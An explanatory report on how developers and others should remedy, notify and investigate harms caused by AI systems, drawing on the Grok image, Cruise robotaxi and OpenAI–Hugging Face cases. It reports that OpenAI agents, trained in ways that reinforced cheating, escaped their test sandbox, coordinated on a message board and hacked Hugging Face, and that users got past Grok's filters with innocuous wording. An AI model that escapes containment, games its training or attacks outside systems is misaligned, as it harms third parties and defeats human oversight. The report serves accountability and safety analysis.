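It can be certain that a system harmed some members of a group but uncertain which ones. Suppose 1,000 people over fifty apply for jobs through a screening tool. A fair tool would reject 700 of them, but this one rejects the same 700 and 50 more. Each of the 750 rejected applicants then has a 50 in 750 chance, or about 7%, of having been rejected because of the bias. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. On these figures alone, no applicant could meet that standard, although the tool harmed 50 of them.

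The UN experts recommend shifting the burden of proof to companies and public authorities, partly because people find it hard to document harm from AI. In this case, the developer or employer would have to show that each applicant would have failed anyway. This works well when there are good records, because someone can reassess the applications and find the 50. Without records, the company would have to compensate all 750, fifteen times the number harmed. Giving each person a fifteenth of a full payment would get the total right but badly undercompensate the 50. The best remedy is therefore to reassess the applications while the jobs are still open. If that is no longer possible, partial payments or a collective payment to the group may be the only options.

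### Does responsibility for others' acts have a limit?

Developers can object that if they have to answer for what other people do with their models, their responsibility has no clear limit. People write threats on word processors and commit fraud by phone, and nobody holds the software company or the phone network responsible. A developer afraid of unlimited liability would monitor its users closely and refuse harmless requests. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop's chatbot that won't discuss cleaning products because of the model provider's safety rules. The economic version of the objection concerns what the legal scholar Ramakrishnan calls externalized benefits, the gains that go to people other than the developer. A developer that paid for all the harm from its model but received only part of the benefit would have too little reason to build useful things.

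This is a good argument against using causal contribution as the only test and against making developers insure the public against every misuse. It is much weaker against the Guiding Principles, under which a developer that is only linked to a harm owes no remedy but must use the leverage it has or can gain. Anderson's test would also limit liability by excluding developers that had no reasonable alternative.

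The comparison with word processors also fails when the developer hosts the model, because the developer runs every request on its own servers and can detect repeated abuse and close the account. *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm*, a study of providers' terms in early 2023, found that providers tried to position themselves as neutral intermediaries. That position is hard to accept because these companies choose the training data, the safeguards and the permitted uses.

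The objection does expose a weakness in the "reasonable alternative" test. After an incident, someone can nearly always identify a design that would have prevented it. Whoever judges the developer should therefore consider what it knew when it released the system and what legitimate users would have lost under the alternative.

### Finding the people affected

A developer trying to find everyone it may owe something to should start with the system's records and check which decisions the faulty version made, when and about whom. Complaints alone will miss people who don't know that an AI system was involved. The developer often won't have names or addresses, so it needs the deployer's help. It then has to look for people the records miss, such as the relatives of those harmed or the person pictured in a fake image.

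Under Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should consult affected people directly, allow for language and other barriers, and pay special attention to vulnerable groups. If direct consultation isn't possible, they can consult credible independent experts, including human rights defenders. These experts can explain what a group is likely to need, but they have no authority to make agreements on its behalf.

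### Who may speak for them

Elected officials have a public mandate and can often obtain documents, call meetings and change the law. But that mandate doesn't cover settling private claims, and their own administration may have bought the system. Victims' groups usually understand the harm best, though they can overlook people who joined late, disagree with the leaders or want no publicity. Lawyers have clear authority to act for their clients but for no one else, and their fees may give them a reason to prefer money to an apology or a safer product. Individuals can speak with certainty only for themselves, and the one most willing to meet the company may not be typical.

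A representative's authority should depend on who gave them the role. An official or a victims' group can advise on how to run a meeting or what would make the system safer. Nobody should give up a person's claim or accept an apology on that person's behalf without their consent. Before negotiating, a developer should ask who chose the representative, who can replace them, and whether a full account of what happened would embarrass the representative.

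It helps if people choose their representatives before anything goes wrong. In 2021 the delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement in Spain that created a commission to supervise changes to its algorithms and pass information to workers. A company should not use its own complaints procedure to bypass a trade union. Outside the workplace such arrangements are rarer. The UN experts criticise the EU's AI Act because it does not provide for individuals to be represented in complaints to the European AI Office, or allow public interest organisations to complain.

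A developer under pressure will be tempted to deal with whoever is easiest to reach agreement with. The Bhopal disaster shows the danger. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant there killed thousands of people. The following year, India's Parliament gave the national government the exclusive right to represent the victims. This suited the company, which could negotiate with one party instead of hundreds of thousands. But the government had a conflict of interest, because it had licensed the plant and state-owned institutions held shares in the subsidiary that ran it.

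In 1989 the Indian government, which had sued for more than $3 billion over the Bhopal gas leak, settled for $470 million without consulting the victims. India's Supreme Court later accepted that the victims should have had a hearing first, but it left the amount unchanged. In 2023 the court refused the government's request to reopen the settlement.

In the benefits case, the model developer would make the equivalent mistake by negotiating only with the welfare office. The office already has a contract and a contact person, and it would probably like to settle quickly. But it also made the wrong decision, and it would have to pay if someone found more people like the cleaner.

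## Stopping the harm and telling the people affected

A developer has to stop the harm on the first day, when it knows least, though it can spend months settling who owes what and who may speak for the victims. It also has to save the evidence, find the people affected, give them urgent help and tell them what happened. Some of this work overlaps, and a quick fix can destroy evidence an investigation will need.

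### Choosing what to switch off

Developers usually choose between four ways of containing a harm.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | The cause is unknown, or the harm is severe and hard to undo | It can hurt people who depend on the system, such as patients |
| Feature block | One function causes the harm, and the rest works without it | Users may reach the same function another way |
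| Regional block | A law, language or deployment confines the problem to one place | Images and decisions cross borders, and users can disguise their location |
| Filter | Harmful requests are easy to recognise, and legitimate use is valuable | Users find ways round it, and nobody knows how well it works until someone tests it |

If an update caused the harm, restoring the previous version may be faster than any of these. In the hospital case that Hopkins and colleagues describe, the speech vendor could return to its older model while it worked on the accents. It would first need to check that doing so wouldn't bring back a security flaw the update had fixed.

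The choice depends mostly on which mistake would be easier to reverse. If a developer switches off a photo editor unnecessarily, its users lose it for a few weeks, but if the developer leaves it on, some people may appear in sexual images that nobody can fully remove from the internet. When the harm is severe and the service is not essential, the developer should begin with a broad restriction and narrow it as evidence comes in. Someone on duty needs the authority to do this without asking the sales team. The developer should write down at the start what evidence would justify switching the feature back on.

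### How xAI contained Grok's images

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a button to the social network X that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users soon got round Grok's filters with innocent-sounding words such as "floss", according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

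X and xAI told the commissioner that they started their crisis protocol on 28 December and immediately began searching for violating images, but they kept the editing tool running. On 8 January xAI blocked requests for sexualised images of identifiable people on @Grok, the public account that replies to users in threads, and limited that account's image tools to paying subscribers. It did not extend the block to its separate app and the chatbot inside X until 14 January.

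Lawmakers and victims called the paywall on Grok's image generation "insulting" and "not effective", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. A paywall makes abusers easier to trace, which was xAI's reason for it, but it leaves the harmful function available to anyone willing to pay.

On 14 January, X announced a filter to stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also announced a regional block on generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, which would apply only where such images were illegal. The regional block offered little to a woman whose picture had been altered by a user in another country.

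Journalists tested the new limits at once. On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change pictures with the edit button. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves, and Grok fulfilled 45 of their 55 requests for sexualised versions between 14 and 16 January. According to dev.ua, it did so 17 times after the reporters had said that the images would humiliate the person shown. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted that the public account was by then producing fewer such images. The block had reduced the most visible abuse, but users could still create these images in private chats.

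Some abuse continued in public too. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, they confirmed 1,526, or about 3%, in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of these the user claimed to be the person shown, so some may have been consensual. The study has no data from before the January measures, so it can't show how much they helped. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half, which suggests that suspending more repeat users would be a simple extra step. X says it suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations, but it evidently missed many.

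X told Canada's privacy commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations". The commissioner replied that the original total was unknown, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its separate app. In June the commissioner concluded that the companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent, and that they had been too slow in taking more than ten days to add technical blocks. The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying that the new safeguards made suspension unnecessary, but agreed to independent audits and quarterly reports. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) explains that the commissioner has no power to force them to comply.

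Other regulators have moved more slowly. Britain's Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and in October narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, without issuing a provisional decision (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had already decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January that was still unresolved in early December. Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. The SpaceX subsidiary that is now responsible for Grok said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

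Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely on 10 and 11 January. On 28 December, xAI could have taken the less drastic step of switching off all editing of photographs of people. The edit button was only days old and Grok could answer questions without it, so legitimate users would have lost little. xAI could have restored the feature once outside testers had failed to get past its filters.

### Saving the evidence before the fix

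Before engineers change anything, they should copy the version of the system that caused the harm, including the model, its hidden instructions, its filter settings and the tools it could use. They should also save the requests and outputs, the actions of any human reviewers, and the times complaints arrived. Companies often delete logs automatically after a set period, so someone has to stop the deletion as soon as the incident is reported. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a company must inform the authorities before it alters a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A copy lets engineers fix the live system without breaking that rule.

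Removing harmful posts can remove evidence. Fontana and colleagues could not analyse 1,436 conversations because the pictures were no longer available. X had refused their earlier request for official access to its data, so they had no other way to recover the pictures. A developer should keep removed material in a restricted store and limit who can open it and for how long. Sexual images of children need separate handling, since possessing them is a crime in most countries. US law requires online services to report such images to a national clearing house and to preserve the contents of the report for a year.

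### Finding people and giving urgent help

X had better means of finding victims than most developers. When a user edited a picture already posted on X, the company could in principle trace it to the account that had posted it and message the owner. It could not do this for pictures uploaded from elsewhere. Using facial recognition to find those victims would mean scanning millions of faces, itself a serious intrusion, so a public notice with a simple way to request a search is better. The Canadian commissioner's report describes the companies' response in detail but does not list contacting the people shown in the images among the steps taken.

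X removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, though someone had to find each image before reporting it. In an audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) reported some sexual images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't require them to tell anyone that an image exists.

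The urgent help people need depends on the harm. Someone in a fake sexual image needs it removed and its digital fingerprint shared so other sites can block copies. Someone whose benefits were wrongly stopped needs money that week, and someone whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm needs a trained person to call. The developer should pay for this help before anyone settles who was at fault, and should not ask for a waiver in return. If its lawyers must approve each case first, the help will come too late to meet the urgent need.

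### What the notice should contain

A useful notice explains what happened, what the developer knows and doesn't yet know, what the person can do now, and whom to contact. In the case of the cleaner whose payslip a benefits tool misread, the welfare office could write:

> On 4 March we refused your claim for housing support. The computer program we used may have read your monthly pay as weekly pay. We have stopped using it for handwritten payslips, and a member of staff will check your claim by Friday. We do not yet know how many other claims are affected. You do not need to apply again. If you are behind on your rent, call Ruth Meyer on the number below today, and she can arrange an emergency payment. You can still appeal, and replying to this letter does not affect your right to go to court.

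The letter identifies the program's error without blaming her handwriting, gives her a date by which something will happen, and separates what the office knows from what it suspects. Many real notices are worse. *You "Might" Be Affected* (Zou et al., 2019) analysed 161 letters that companies had sent after data breaches and found that most were hard to read and that many used vague words such as "may" to describe the recipient's risk.

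A notice about a sexual image needs extra care because the recipient may not know the image exists. The notice should never include the image or describe it in detail. A short first message can say that the company has found altered pictures of the person and let them choose how much more to learn and from whom. If the person is a child, the company should consult child-protection specialists before contacting the family, since a relative may have made the image.

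### Telling people before the facts are complete

Developers often want to wait until they understand the incident, because an early notice can be wrong and can alarm people who turn out to be unaffected. Police may also ask for a short delay. But the cleaner may miss her deadline to appeal while engineers test their explanation, and a woman who doesn't know about a fake image of her cannot warn her employer. Delay also prevents public bodies from acting. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its portals in June.

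European data-protection law lets a company reporting a breach to a regulator supply the details in phases, and Article 73 of the AI Act likewise allows an incomplete first report. Developers can take the same approach with victims by sending a short first notice and promising an update on a fixed date, even if there is nothing new to add.

A developer can justifiably notify people on reasonable suspicion if the harm is serious and continuing. If the harm is minor and has stopped, taking a few days to check who was affected may spare many people needless worry. In either case, the developer should not wait until it is certain of the cause, because the people affected usually need to know that a decision was wrong long before they need to know why the model made it.

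### Whom the law requires developers to tell

Most new AI laws send the report to an authority. The duty to inform individuals comes mainly from older laws about personal data.

| Law | What triggers it | Who must be told, and when | Must victims be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | National market regulator, within 15 days at most, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents | No |
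| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident at a developer of the largest models | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; within 24 hours an authority able to act, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar incident at a similar developer | State oversight office, within 72 hours | No |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of security affecting personal data | Data-protection regulator, within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Yes, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
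| US state breach laws | Unauthorised access to listed kinds of personal data | Varies by state, and often includes the attorney general | Yes, with exceptions |

Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This reporting duty has little practical effect yet because it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but again doesn't require them to tell the people harmed.

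SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so victims cannot get them by asking the state.

None of these laws would have helped most of the people in the cases so far. The four Kenwood students would have received nothing under SB 53, because Omnilert doesn't build the largest models and a false gun alert is not a catastrophe as the law defines it. If the cleaner lived in the EU, the misreading might count as a serious incident from December 2027. The tool's maker would then report it to a regulator, but she could still hear nothing. The Act does give people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to know that a system was used and a right to ask for an explanation, but the right to an explanation would help her only if she already suspected a problem.

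A different legal gap affects the people in Grok's images. Breach-notification rules generally assume that someone has lost, stolen or exposed data that a company held. Grok made new images at a user's request, working much as xAI had built it. The Canadian commissioner decided that a deepfake is the personal information of the person it shows, and that making one can create "a real risk of significant harm", but did not recommend that the companies notify those people. A developer can therefore comply with the law without telling any of the victims.

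### Does notification help?

The best evidence comes from US laws requiring disclosure of data breaches, which states adopted at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses this variation and identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate the laws' effect. It finds that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

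Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) covered a longer period and compared each state with a weighted mix of states that had not yet passed such a law. A basic duty to inform consumers had only a small effect. Laws that also required companies to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. Both studies count reports rather than thefts, and a letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and report fraud they would have missed. Notification may therefore prevent more theft than these studies show, and the 4% rise may not reflect more crime.

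The effects are small partly because notices often fail to reach people. Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people the breaches that had exposed their data, and the participants had not known about 74% of them. People respond when a notice offers something concrete. In a 2016 survey by the research organisation RAND, 62% of those who recalled a breach notice said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring.

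These results support telling a regulator as well as the victims, and sending notices only when the recipient can do something or has a good reason to know. They are weak evidence of how much notices help after AI incidents. Identity theft has many causes, so a letter about one breach can prevent only a little of it, whereas a letter that reverses a wrong refusal of benefits could end the whole harm. Someone who learns about a fake image may be able to do little about it, and the main reason to tell them is that the image shows their face and they should decide how to respond.

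### How the United States treats families after a plane crash

Relatives of people killed in US air crashes in the 1990s complained of unanswered phone lines and long waits to learn whether someone had been on board. Congress responded with the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act of 1996. Under the Act, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, appoints a director of family support as the families' point of contact with the government. The American Red Cross coordinates emotional support. Airlines must have a plan ready for a crash, including a free phone line and trained staff. They commonly assign one employee to help each family.

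Airlines have to notify a family as soon as they confirm that its relative was on board, in person where practicable, even if they are still checking other names. As far as it can, the NTSB briefs families about the crash and what it has found before it briefs the press. For more than six weeks after a crash, the Act also bars lawyers, and anyone the families might sue, from approaching them uninvited about a possible lawsuit. So an airline can offer practical help immediately but cannot use the same visit to seek a low settlement.

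AI developers could copy most of the aviation model without a new law. A liaison should be one named person, outside the legal department and press office, who can arrange money, removal of content or a meeting. If the developer plans to publish a statement at noon, it should call the people harmed that morning, give them the same facts and leave time for questions. At Kenwood this would have meant four phone calls. The evidence for the aviation model comes more from long practice than from controlled studies, but these steps are cheap enough to try.

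The airline model depends on a passenger list and an independent investigator, which AI incidents usually lack. A developer may have to build a list of the people affected. The NTSB is independent of the airline, so families don't have to rely on the company's own account of the crash. A developer can partly make up for the lack of an independent investigator by letting an outside organisation run the phone line and attend the briefings.

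A company could not assign a liaison to everyone in three million images, but it could start with children and private individuals. Private individuals made up roughly a fifth of the targets in the sample that Fontana and colleagues studied, although their software often misjudged who was a public figure. Unlike celebrities, who usually have lawyers and agents to demand removal, a schoolgirl may have only the reporting form, so a person should answer her report.

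## Finding out what happened

People harmed by an AI system need an investigation to establish what caused the harm, who knew about the risk and when, and whether it could happen again. The Kenwood students already know that Gun Detect mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. They don't know why police came after officials had cancelled the alert, or how many false alarms Omnilert had seen before theirs. What the company knew determines whether the failure was one of competence or integrity, and can affect damages. The chance of another false alarm matters to any pupil who walks past the same cameras every day.

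### Technical and organisational causes

The *technical cause* is the fault in the system. The *organisational cause* is whatever let that fault reach people, such as a rushed launch or an ignored warning. In the benefits case, the technical cause was the misread payslip. The organisational causes were a tool that gave no warning of a known weakness and a caseworker with too little time to check. Engineers who investigate tend to stop at the misreading because that is what they can repair, but the caseworker would still have too little time to catch the next error.

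In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the technical cause partly to training that had reinforced cheating and partly to tasks that the agents could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

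The organisational cause gets much less space. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected server and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. This is probably the more important finding for Hugging Face, because it means someone at OpenAI had seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing the processes that had shaped its response.

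### Who should investigate

Developers can choose between several kinds of investigator, and the differences matter most when the findings are embarrassing.

| Investigator | Who appoints it | Who sees the evidence | Who can redact | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Managers or the board | Company staff | The company | The company, if anyone |
| Outside counsel | Managers or the board | The lawyers and any experts they hire | The company, as the client | The company, if it chooses |
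| Contracted evaluator | The company, by agreement | The evaluator, within agreed limits | Usually the company, within agreed limits | The evaluator |
| Public investigator | The law or the government | The investigator, often with power to demand it | The investigator, under secrecy and privacy laws | The investigator |

An internal review is the fastest way to find out what happened, and a developer needs one anyway to stop the harm, but the staff who run it may have to investigate their own managers. Outside lawyers can question executives and read their messages, but their duty is to the developer as their client. Outside evaluators understand the models better than most lawyers do, but they see only what the company provides and may hope to be invited back. A public investigator such as the US National Transportation Safety Board is the most independent, but its investigations often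 take a year or more, and few countries have anything similar for AI.

For a minor harm, an internal review read by someone outside the company is usually enough. If someone has died or suffered serious injury, or if senior managers may have ignored a warning, the company should not choose the investigator alone. If no public investigator is available, it can let the people harmed choose one from a shortlist.

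### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then, with her trapped underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

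Exponent, an engineering consultancy, later worked out the technical cause. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact instead of staying still. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day Cruise held video calls with officials, including some from the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Its staff planned to let officials see the dragging in the full video, so nobody mentioned it aloud. In three of the calls, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written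 report to NHTSA. It told reporters that a human driver had caused the crash, which was true of the first collision, and did not correct this account when it knew more.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

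Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, police and the press. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and gathered more than 200,000 documents, and Cruise published their report in January 2024. They did not find that anyone had intended to deceive regulators, but they blamed poor leadership and coordination, errors of judgement, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. Because Cruise's leaders were so intent on correcting the false story that their car had caused the first collision, they left out that it had then dragged the pedestrian.

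Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. In December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

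All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials or left out, not for the collision. The woman's settlement, which the press put at between $8 million and $12 million, was larger than the three combined but tiny compared with the loss of the business. Cruise's account was only one reason for that loss. The company was already losing billions of dollars, its cars had obstructed fire crews, and GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition when it withdrew. The DMV also had safety grounds for its suspension. But a regulator that has caught a company leaving out the worst fact has little reason to believe the company's assurances about safety, and Cruise never resumed carrying passengers in driverless cars.

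A developer in the same position should state the worst thing it knows at the start of the meeting, repeat it in writing, and tell the injured person the same thing. Quinn Emanuel was assigned to examine the company's dealings with officials and journalists, so even its unusually candid investigation was not designed to answer the injured woman's questions.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI came under pressure to explain the Hugging Face breach almost as soon as it disclosed its role on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, as Fortune (2026) noted. It published the report on 26 August.

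The same day, three outside researchers published their own findings after six days of work at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They read message-board entries and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

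The researchers' terms were much narrower than a public investigator's. OpenAI set the dates and could redact any non-public information. The researchers could describe these terms, and they reported that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. The scope began on 26 June, a month after the internal team had seen the first warning signs, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

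Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate in future, a pressure that affects any evaluator who works by invitation. This worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness is a reason to trust them. But someone harmed by the agents would want an investigator who didn't have to worry about losing future access.

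Members of Congress wanted to know whether OpenAI had been negligent. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), they complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for a full investigation by Congress. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI replied by pointing them to its own publications and to the METR and Redwood findings. Those findings could not show whether OpenAI had been negligent, because it had kept its safeguards out of scope. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy leaders asked the administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors.

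### The dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

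Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three said that the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They also said that senior people supported Balesni's work with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had granted this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She said she had opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to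 the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company may have to dismiss someone who shares secrets improperly, even if that person works on safety, and employment law can limit what it may say about the dismissal. But whichever account is correct, the dispute could weaken later investigations, because engineers who have to talk to outside investigators may reasonably decide to say as little as possible.

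Developers can reduce this risk by writing rules before an incident. The rules should specify what staff may give to investigators and who can approve exceptions, and they should protect anyone who follows them in good faith. If the company wants to discipline a person who helped an investigation, someone outside the management chain should review the decision first. Korbak and colleagues asked for part of this, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

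### Embedded evaluators

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

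OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

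Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

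OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

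These arrangements assess models and safety practices. They were not made to find out what happened to a particular person, but some of their terms would matter a great deal to victims:

- **Internal models.** About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model. Transluce could not publish its findings on such a model, even if it had hurt someone outside the company.
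- **Refused requests.** If investigators publish what the company refused to show them, the people harmed can ask a court or regulator for it.
- **The unredacted report.** Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People harmed need a reader outside the company as well, such as a regulator or an ombudsman.
- **Scope.** An evaluator who can examine models but not management decisions will miss the organisational cause.

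A developer could add an incident clause to its contracts with evaluators. If its system seriously harmed someone, evaluators already on site could secure the evidence and start investigating the same day, with a scope that the people harmed had helped write.

### Legal privilege and disclosure

Companies often ask lawyers to run an investigation so that they can keep the results confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told their company's lawyers, but the government could still ask the employees the same questions. A family that hasn't sued can't compel employees to answer, so it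 may learn nothing from an investigation if the report is privileged.

The best argument for privilege is that staff speak more freely to lawyers when their words will stay private. Companies also fear that disclosure will raise their legal costs. But secrecy can hurt the company too. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), found that lawyers handling data breaches often told technical investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. A company that follows such advice may protect itself in court but not learn how to prevent the next breach.

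The most practical way round the problem is to produce a separate factual report. One team establishes the facts for publication, while another helps the lawyers assess liability. The retailer Target did something similar after its 2013 data breach, and in 2015 a court let it keep most of the lawyers' material confidential. The two investigations have to be genuinely separate, however. In 2021 the law firm Clark Hill claimed to have run two, but the court saw little evidence of a second one and ordered the firm to hand over the report it had withheld.

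The factual report should contain a timeline, the technical cause, what warnings staff received and when, how many people were affected, and what has changed since. It can leave out legal advice and the names of junior employees. A developer can also publish its lawyers' findings, as Cruise did, though this may require it to disclose related documents in court.

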